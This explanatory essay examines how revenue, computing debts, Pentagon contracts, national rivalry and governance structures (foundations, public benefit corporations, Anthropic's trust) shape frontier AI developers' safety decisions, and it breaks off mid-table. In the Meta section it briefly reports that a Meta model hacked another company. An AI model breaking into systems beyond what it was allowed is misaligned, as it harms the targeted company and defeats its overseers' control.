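# Military, commercial and national-rivalry incentives in frontier AI development, compared with defensive and beneficial aims

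## The question and how it can be answered

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, or models close to them. The best known are the American companies OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), Meta, and xAI (which Elon Musk founded). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind. Several developers say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

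A developer's main asset is its model weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, even without the developer's permission, so thieves and foreign intelligence services might want them.

Most of these companies also claim a public purpose. Google DeepMind says it is "working to ensure AI benefits everyone". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. The same companies compete hard for customers and capital, most of them sell to armed forces, and some urge their governments to stay ahead of China. OpenAI recognized this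 tension early and wrote in its Charter that it worried about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

Which of these incentives and aims decides what the companies do? People who argue about this often fail to address each other's points, partly because they treat several incentives as one and partly because they count different things as evidence.

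### Customers, investors and governments

The most detailed information about a developer's finances comes from Anthropic, which had to publish a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its customers are mostly businesses. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 of them pay at least $1 million a year, and that the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of revenue in the first six months came through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers.

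Those three companies are also Anthropic's investors, its suppliers of computing power and its competitors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, estimates that Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion for computing, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that those projected stakes generally carry no votes, while a company belonging to the founders would hold 50.1% of the voting power. Any influence Amazon and Google have over Anthropic therefore probably comes from the computing and the sales channel.

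Other developers look different. Google pays for much of its AI work out of advertising, which Anthropic has no plans to sell.

The United States is the most important government buyer of AI, and its main buyer is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Dawson, Denford and Desouza, in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, counted 1,743 federal AI contracts, of which the department held 1,319, with 98.9% of the potential value. The biggest vendors on their list are contractors such as Palantir, MITRE and Booz Allen Hamilton, and frontier models often reach the military inside another company's product. For example, Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for choosing and striking targets, includes language models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Toh and Mullins (2026) in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*.

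Governments also regulate the companies, as the European Union does through its AI Act. Axios reported in June 2026 that President Trump had yet to issue an order that could require developers to share new models with regulators before release. A government can be a company's customer, rule-maker and opponent in court at the same time, and the US government has played all three roles for Anthropic.

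### Four kinds of incentive

The most familiar incentives are commercial. A developer wants revenue, a high valuation and a lead over its rivals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) attributes the rush to develop AI to market competition, shareholders and finite cash reserves, and adds that a company does not bear all the losses from the risks it creates. For example, if a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital bears most of the loss.

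Military demand is the incentive that armed forces create as customers. It can affect developers that don't build weapons, because AI models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems and help an army break into someone else's. According to Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR*, Anthropic's Pentagon agreement gave the company revenue, legitimacy and access to unusually demanding applications.

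National rivalry is the wish for one's own country to lead in AI, or the fear that another country will. It can exist without military demand, and military demand without it, though the two are easily confused. A company that has never sold to an army can still argue against a safety rule on the ground that Chinese companies would ignore it, while one that sells logistics software to the Pentagon may have no view about China.

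Researchers sometimes merge commercial and national rivalry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a single category, "competitive dynamics", for both developers and states racing for "strategic or economic advantage". This is reasonable for a list of risks, since a rushed release is dangerous whatever the reason, but it is less useful for finding out why anyone rushed. The remedy may depend on that reason. For example, a domestic law that binds every American developer equally would ease commercial pressure among them but might do nothing about fear of China.

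Defensive and beneficial aims are the remaining kind, and include preventing accidents and misuse, protecting computer networks, and finding medicines. The word "defensive" can mislead here, because a sale to a defence ministry counts as military demand whether or not it protects anybody.

### Why agreement between incentives proves little

These incentives often favour the same action. A product that defends companies against hackers earns money and protects people. Making a model more truthful is safety work that also improves the product, since companies can be held liable for their chatbots' mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice its chatbot had given a passenger about fares. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes more generally that, for many types of accident, fierce competition should push companies to invest considerably in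 safety. One expert in the survey of 272 similarly suggested that developers want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, because the public and regulators would turn on them.

Distillation is a messier example. It means training one model on another's answers, collected through a huge number of queries. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. Blocking them protects Anthropic's market position and keeps American technology from a rival country. Anthropic also warned that the copies could lack safeguards. Enforcement costs Anthropic some revenue. Fried reports that customers breaking its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation. But a company that cared only about money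 might well give up that revenue to keep competitors from catching up.

Suppose two companies sell the same cyber-defence tool, one to protect people and the other to get rich. As long as the tool is safe and profitable, an outsider cannot tell the companies apart. Now suppose both discover that attackers could use the tool as easily as defenders, and that a fix would take six months, during which a competitor would win their customers. The two companies should then start to behave differently, and an observer can't learn much about either until they do.

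There is reason to think such conflicts are real. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is optimistic about everyday accidents but argues that frontier developers neglect research into rare catastrophes. This is roughly what one would expect if developers acted mainly on commercial incentives, since customers notice when a chatbot invents a refund policy but not when the chance of disaster falls slightly.

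Profit dominates safety at a company if the company usually takes the profitable choice when it differs from the safer one and the company is free to take either. The same definition works for any other pair of incentives. It concerns decisions, so it does not imply that the people in charge are insincere, and it does not depend on how much revenue comes from each source.

The definition allows for degrees. A company that turns down $200 million on principle might not turn down $200 billion, so the amount matters as well as the decision. Companies also differ, and the same company can change over time. The conflicts reported in newspapers are probably unrepresentative, because outsiders may never hear that a manager cut a safety test short by a week to meet a launch date.

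### Three tests

One source of evidence is what developers say about their aims, which outsiders can then hold them to. A prospectus is a better source than a blog post because US law makes companies liable for misleading statements in it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies say anything like this about their products. But lawyers write risk warnings partly to protect the company from later lawsuits, so this one is not purely an admission of risk.

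A company may describe its aims differently to different audiences. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic used the filing to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If so, the company's words to investors understate its safety aims, and its words to idealistic recruits might overstate them. Stated aims don't show what a company would do when safety conflicts with its commercial interests. The closest evidence is what the company says it would do in that conflict. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company even if no other company does, but would join in pacing frontier development only if the whole industry did.

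A second kind of evidence is where a company's money comes from and where it goes, which is good for showing what pressure the company is under. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and have made no multiyear commitment, Fried notes, while the company's computing contracts run for years and require minimum payments. The October filing put these computing commitments at $637 billion. A company in that position has to keep selling, and a long pause in releases would hurt it whatever its founders believe.

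Revenue is a poor guide to motive, however. An organisation that wanted only to make AI safe would still need billions of dollars to train frontier models, so large sales do not prove greed. A company may also value a customer that brings in little revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, later obtained records of the companies' military work through a lawsuit. TBR, a consultancy, calculates in *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir* that $200 million was 0.8% of OpenAI's reported annualised revenue in early 2026. TBR nonetheless thinks the strategic value is much bigger, because Anthropic's exclusion made OpenAI the default supplier of frontier models to defence buyers.

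Headline figures also need careful reading. Dawson and colleagues put the potential value of federal AI contracts in 2026 at $91.8 billion, but the government had formally committed to spend only $7.2 billion. Safety budgets are even harder to interpret. If a developer pays engineers to stop its model from generating fabricated information, an accountant could reasonably record the cost as either safety or product quality.

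The strongest evidence of a company's priorities is what it gives up when its aims conflict. In the best-known case, in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from certain government work. Anthropic warned that this could cost it billions of dollars, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

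That looks like a sacrifice, and it is better evidence than any mission statement. But Anthropic only ever objected to two military uses of AI, so the case cannot show that the company would turn down military work in general. The refusal also turned out to have commercial benefits. According to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower, cited by Quartz, ChatGPT uninstalls jumped 295% in a day when OpenAI announced its deal, and Claude downloads rose 51% over the same weekend. Anthropic may not have foreseen this. What a company expected to lose is a better guide to its priorities than what it actually lost, but outsiders can rarely see those expectations.

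Sacrifices can also be temporary or have causes other than principle. Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting platform, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Conscience or fear of losing engineers could explain that decision. By May 2026, Google was one of seven companies with new agreements to put AI on classified military networks, according to IBTimes UK's *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment*. A company that has made no visible sacrifice may still have principles, since it may not have faced a hard choice yet.

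How a company acts when its incentives conflict with its stated aims should therefore count as the strongest evidence. Statements and money are mainly useful for working out what the company thought was at stake.

### Framing

How people describe AI can change which choices look sensible. Communication researchers call this framing. In the standard definition, from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame or what to do about it.

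In the classic demonstration, which Entman retells, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. Other participants faced the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Just 22% of this group chose the certain option, although only the wording had changed.

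Two framings recur in arguments about AI. Weapon framing means describing AI mainly as something like a weapon, often a nuclear one, which makes it natural to worry about which country gets it first and to think of guarded laboratories, secrecy and treaties. Tool framing means describing AI mainly as a general-purpose product whose effects depend on its users, which makes it natural to think about customers, misuse and liability. Both descriptions fit dual-use technology, but each leaves something out. Entman thought that what a framing omits could matter as much as what it includes. He observed that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news presented two options, war now or sanctions now with war probably later, and rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

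Entman also warned against assuming that a frame influences people just because it is present, since its effect depends on what the audience already believes. A senator who calls AI the new atomic bomb may have voted for the same budget anyway. Showing that weapon framing changed what a government did therefore requires finding a decision that would have gone differently without it.

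## Missions and legal forms: what ties developers to beneficial aims

### The aims compared

Most frontier developers say they are working for everyone, but they disagree about what that requires. OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and Google DeepMind uses similar words. Anthropic puts safety first, with the mission of "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI". When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said it would try to understand the true nature of the universe. DeepSeek describes its purpose as unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity. xAI and DeepSeek state research ambitions without naming a beneficiary or a danger, so it is hard to see what either company could do to violate them.

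The longest statement is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay in which its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that the main danger is a few companies or governments keeping superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) to themselves. He argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. The lawyer example works because both sides in a lawsuit can use the same tool in the same way. That is less obvious for biology, where an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to make and distribute a treatment. Zuckerberg admits that there are few precedents for judging biological risk, and proposes to adjust if harmful examples appear.

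He thinks the most dangerous thing a developer can do is train a powerful model and keep it. Anthropic did something close to this with its Mythos model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the company gave Mythos to partners to find security flaws and did not release it widely. Both companies say they want AI to benefit everyone, but what Anthropic considers responsible is close to what the other company considers most dangerous.

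Zuckerberg also recommends what Meta's business already does, which is give free products to billions of people. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, points out that his essay never mentions advertising, which pays for most of Meta's computing and brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. He appeals to national rivalry too, warning that delaying American models by even a month could endanger American leadership. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. But he probably didn't invent the philosophy for the occasion, because he set out much the same aim a year earlier in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025).

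### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies. If its managers privately gave Anthropic a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years, the promise would seem to apply, unless they also thought that OpenAI was further ahead or that Anthropic was not value-aligned. Either is easy to believe about a competitor.

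Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, lists the promise among the safeguards that survived the October 2025 restructuring. The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for anyone (Euronews, 2026). The promise may still formally stand, because leaving it out of a new document does not repeal it. OpenAI is not known to have changed any decision because of it.

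OpenAI has rewritten its mission as well. American nonprofits describe their mission in an annual tax filing, and Fortune (2026) counted six changes over nine OpenAI filings. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compares the versions and shows that the filing for 2024 cut the text to one sentence and removed the references to safety and to freedom from "a need to generate financial return". OpenAI says the words changed "to serve the same goal", and it still talks about safety elsewhere. The change is weak evidence, because the wording of a tax form doesn't affect how models are trained, but it went in the direction a sceptic would have predicted.

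A contract term with more practical force also appears to have ended. Under it, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate investor, would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced the clause back to 2019 and concluded that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

### The foundation and the public benefit corporation

Until October 2025, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. OpenAI then turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it and Microsoft holds about 27%, but the foundation kept more power than its stake implies. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a memorandum with California's attorney general under which the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt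 the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

OpenAI's agreement gives the foundation power over the company's directors and gives the state attorney general grounds to act if OpenAI breaks the agreement. Unlike most people who oversee developers, the attorney general has a staff of lawyers and neither owns shares in the company nor works for it.

One weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined both the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote, according to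 the OpenAI Foundation. Normally, though, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether the committee has ever stopped a release because, as Aprill says, OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how it governs itself.

The board of OpenAI's old nonprofit once used its greatest power, firing Altman on 17 November 2023 and saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had prompted the firing, although people often describe the episode as profit defeating safety. The episode is better evidence of the limits of legal power in general, because the directors had the right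 to dismiss Altman but could not make the staff accept it.

The public benefit form, which Anthropic also uses, binds directors less than its name suggests. Delaware law, which governs both companies, requires directors to weigh the stated purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders can sue directors who fail to do so, even though the supposed beneficiary is humanity. In a listed company, those shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts will generally accept an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would have made it. The form therefore mostly protects directors who already want to give up some profit, and does little to constrain those who don't.

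A company can also drop the form. xAI started out as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up the status in 2024.

### Musk v. OpenAI

As a donor, Musk tried to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. He had given it $38 million in its first years, and he accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a business behind his back. He wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. According to Ruwitch (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

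Documents from the dispute are awkward for both sides. Emails that OpenAI published before the trial show that in 2017 Musk favoured a for-profit arm and wanted majority ownership and control of it. In private notes from the same year, disclosed through the lawsuit, OpenAI's Brockman wondered what would get him to $1 billion. He also wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and then converted it three months later, their statement would have been a lie.

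Private notes are better evidence of motive than a mission statement, because the writer isn't trying to impress anyone. These notes show a founder who wanted money and was uneasy about how that would look. But they come from one person during a few tense months. Someone can also want both to be rich and for AGI to go well.

The trial did not settle which motive prevailed, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine-person advisory jury in Oakland reached its verdict on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding on timing, according to Fortune (2026), and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

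Musk had three years to sue, while OpenAI moved away from its original structure over most of a decade. Other donors can face the same problem when an organization changes gradually, because the first small changes give them little to complain about and the time to sue may have run out by the time the change is obvious.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic ties itself to its mission mainly through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, which in practice means four of seven. The seven co-founders hold a voting majority on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors, through a single special share.

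*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), reports that the trust can block important decisions but that Anthropic has not disclosed the trust's terms. Both accounts could be right if the important decisions are things like selling the company, but outsiders can't check this.

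The rules for overruling the trustees are also partly secret. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a failsafe for shareholders. A large enough majority of them can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows over time, but the exact percentages are not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Only the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust if trustees depart from its purpose, so the public again has no way to do so.

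In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four built their reputation in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a general good-governance body.

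The trust has chosen directors, including Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, but there is no public example of the trust or its directors stopping a release or overruling management. In early October the trust lacked its board majority because one of its four seats was vacant, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking any tie. It is also unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on this. The board does have a safety and risk committee, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports consisted in October of Narasimhan and a former Trump White House official.

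Google DeepMind has nothing comparable. It spent years asking Google for more legal independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without Google granting it. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check each model against them because Zuckerberg does not think he should decide alone, but he controls most of the votes that elect those directors.

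### Money for safety and science

Few spending figures are available for comparing developers. OpenAI made the clearest commitment in 2023, when it said that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling superhuman AI. It broke up the team doing this research less than a year later, and Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share. Outsiders rarely see a more direct conflict between safety and product work, because a chip cannot run a safety experiment and serve customers at the same time.

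The charitable sums are much larger, though so far they are mostly promises. OpenAI's foundation announced in 2025 that it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and making society resilient to AI. Anthropic has put 846.8 million of its own shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. KSL reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make the shares worth about $75 billion. The company can give this money to charities or use it to support its mission in other ways, and a developer that thinks its own success is good for the world could count many kinds of spending as support for its mission.

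Google DeepMind has the best record in science. It used its AlphaFold system to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins and released the predictions for free. Two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Google's parent company also set up a business, Isomorphic Labs, to develop drugs with the technology. Zuckerberg's main scientific example in his essay is a set of free biological models from Biohub. But Biohub is a charity that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, founded, so the example is weak evidence of how Meta spends its own money.

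### Marketing or commitment?

A mission is useful to a business even if none of its leaders believe in it. It helps recruit researchers who could earn high pay elsewhere, and it reassures customers and regulators. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* interprets Meta's essay as one of a series that Zuckerberg writes to serve his company's purposes.

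Investors don't seem very worried that the missions will cost them money. Axios suggested in June 2026 that some might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its public benefit duty, yet by October its expected valuation would have made it the most valuable public benefit corporation in the world. Perhaps they expected growth to outweigh the duty, or didn't expect the duty to matter. They don't give up much by accepting founder control either. Lichtenberg reports that since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years.

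Defenders of the founders can point to real costs. Anthropic risked billions of dollars by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and it presumably gave up revenue by restricting Mythos, although a shortage of computing power or a fear of lawsuits could also explain that restriction. Its co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledges are good evidence that getting rich is not their aim, but weaker evidence that they would slow down, because someone who plans to give a fortune to good causes still has a reason to want a bigger one.

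Recruiting people with a mission can also make the mission harder to abandon. Engineers who joined for safety may leave if the company stops caring about it, and a group of OpenAI employees who left partly over safety founded Anthropic. Employees have visibly changed more decisions than any charter or trust has. In 2018, Google employees pushed the company out of a military project. In 2023, OpenAI employees, many of whom held equity they hoped to sell, brought back a chief executive who had been fired by the board legally responsible for the mission.

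## Commercial competition: revenue, capital and release decisions

### From the computing bill to the release date

Commercial pressure on a frontier developer starts with the cost of computing. Each generation of models usually takes more computing power to train than the last, and a popular model needs still more to answer its users. A developer can pay for this by raising money from investors, or by signing contracts that spread the cost of chips and data centres over many years. Both depend on growth, because investors are paying for future sales and the contract payments are due even if customers don't come. To grow, a developer needs the best model, or at least the cheapest good one. So if a safety team asks for another month before a launch, the company may lose sales to a competitor and have less money to train its next model.

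Anthropic's accounts support the first steps of this argument. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The company had taken in $11.6 billion the quarter before, and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Operating expenses grew faster than revenue from the second quarter to the third, rising from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought on short-term contracts, which costs it much more than power bought under multiyear deals. The expenses also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

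A company that pays extra for short-term computing has a good reason to sign long contracts. In its November filing, Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

The dates of Anthropic's contract payments matter more than their total. According to 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑*, a Korean report on the filing, Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue over that time would be about $68 billion. It has to pay $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. If that figure includes the first year's payments, the rest comes to about $116 billion a year, so Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 70% to cover these contracts alone. It could raise more capital instead, but investors would probably want growth too.

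OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Investors have to fund the difference. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off a stock market listing until 2027. That valuation is about 25 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion, which makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

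Events in mid-2026 suggest that many customers move to the best or cheapest model. OpenAI's revenue grew by only 18% in the second quarter, when Anthropic overtook it for the first time. OpenAI then released new models, cut its prices aggressively and put more effort into agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% to 47% over the same period, and Mowshowitz attributes much of this to a spell when its models compared less well with its rivals'. The two companies count sales through partners differently, as Dina notes, so changes in each company's own growth rate are better evidence than comparisons of their total revenue.

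Anthropic gets most of its revenue from usage fees, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who pay by usage can switch easily, since sending half their work to a competitor cuts their bill immediately.

### What a month's delay might cost

Growth of 47% a quarter is about 14% a month. If all of Anthropic's growth had come a month later, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $15 billion instead of $17 billion. Delaying a single model should cost less than $2 billion a quarter, because customers would keep using the older ones unless a competitor won them over in the meantime. But the $2 billion figure gives a rough idea of what a manager is weighing when someone asks for more time.

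Anthropic could afford such a loss. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an argument that investors and computing providers won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company that starts out caring about safety has to behave like a profit maximiser. This seems too strong for Anthropic in 2026, because its founders hold most of the votes and it has enough money to pause for some months. The argument fits OpenAI better, because OpenAI is making losses and needs new money from investors.

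Delay looks much worse to someone who thinks the winner of the race will stay ahead permanently. In an early pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up (quoted in a footnote in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). The revenue figures don't support this so far, because Anthropic came from behind to pass OpenAI and OpenAI then recovered.

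But the same belief could become true if AI starts to do most of the work of building better AI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this its core business plan, and as saying the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A month earlier, in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He names AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as one of his two main reasons for concern, and writes that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic is telling investors that it needs something its chief executive thinks may be too dangerous to pursue. This is an unusually clear example of commercial competition conflicting with a stated aim, although Anthropic could reply that it plans to do the same work more carefully than others.

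OpenAI also seems to have changed its mind about advertising because of its losses. Altman had called ads in ChatGPT a "last resort", but OpenAI began showing them in February 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By August the company expected its advertising business to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of its annualised revenue. Ads aren't a safety problem in themselves, and they help pay for a free service. Still, OpenAI lost some goodwill by changing its policy and gained little money from it, at least at first.

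### The size of a military contract

Anthropic's Pentagon contract became smaller relative to its revenue as the company grew. When Anthropic signed the contract in July 2025, the $200 million cap equaled about 14% of its revenue for that quarter. The cap equaled about 4% of quarterly revenue when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, and about 1.2% in the third quarter of 2026. The 4% figure is based on first-quarter revenue of about $4.8 billion, which is implied by Anthropic's growth rates.

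The $200 million is a cap, and the Pentagon could have spent much less. The comparison also leaves out military sales through partners such as Palantir, which could be larger. Even so, Anthropic loses more to ordinary price competition than it would by losing the contract's full value. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, three times the cap. The direct revenue from such a contract is therefore unlikely to explain what a large developer does. If military demand has a strong influence, it is probably through partner sales or the government's power to help and punish companies.

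### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. These frameworks are useful evidence about competition because some describe what the developer will do if its competitors are less careful.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the risk of severe harm from, for example, models that help people make biological weapons. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI said it might adjust the framework's requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected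 to the clause. OpenAI still uses the framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's conditions about overall risk and a more protective level are weaker than they look. If a careless company released a model that gives good instructions for making a pathogen, a second model with the same flaw would add little to the overall risk, since anyone who wanted the instructions could already get them. And if that company had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could easily be more protective. Several developers with similar clauses could each lower their standards a little in response to the others, and the least careful of them would set the limit. But OpenAI has promised to admit publicly when it uses the clause, so outsiders would at least know.

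Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. Since 2023 it had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, although earlier versions of the promise left room to revise it if other developers did not make similar commitments. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

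Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is reasonable, but almost any company that thinks itself more careful than its competitors could use it to justify almost any release. Anthropic gave up the firmer promise because it expected such a conflict with rivals, though it admits that none has arisen yet.

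The policy now contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern models Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning they could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or roughly double the rate of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
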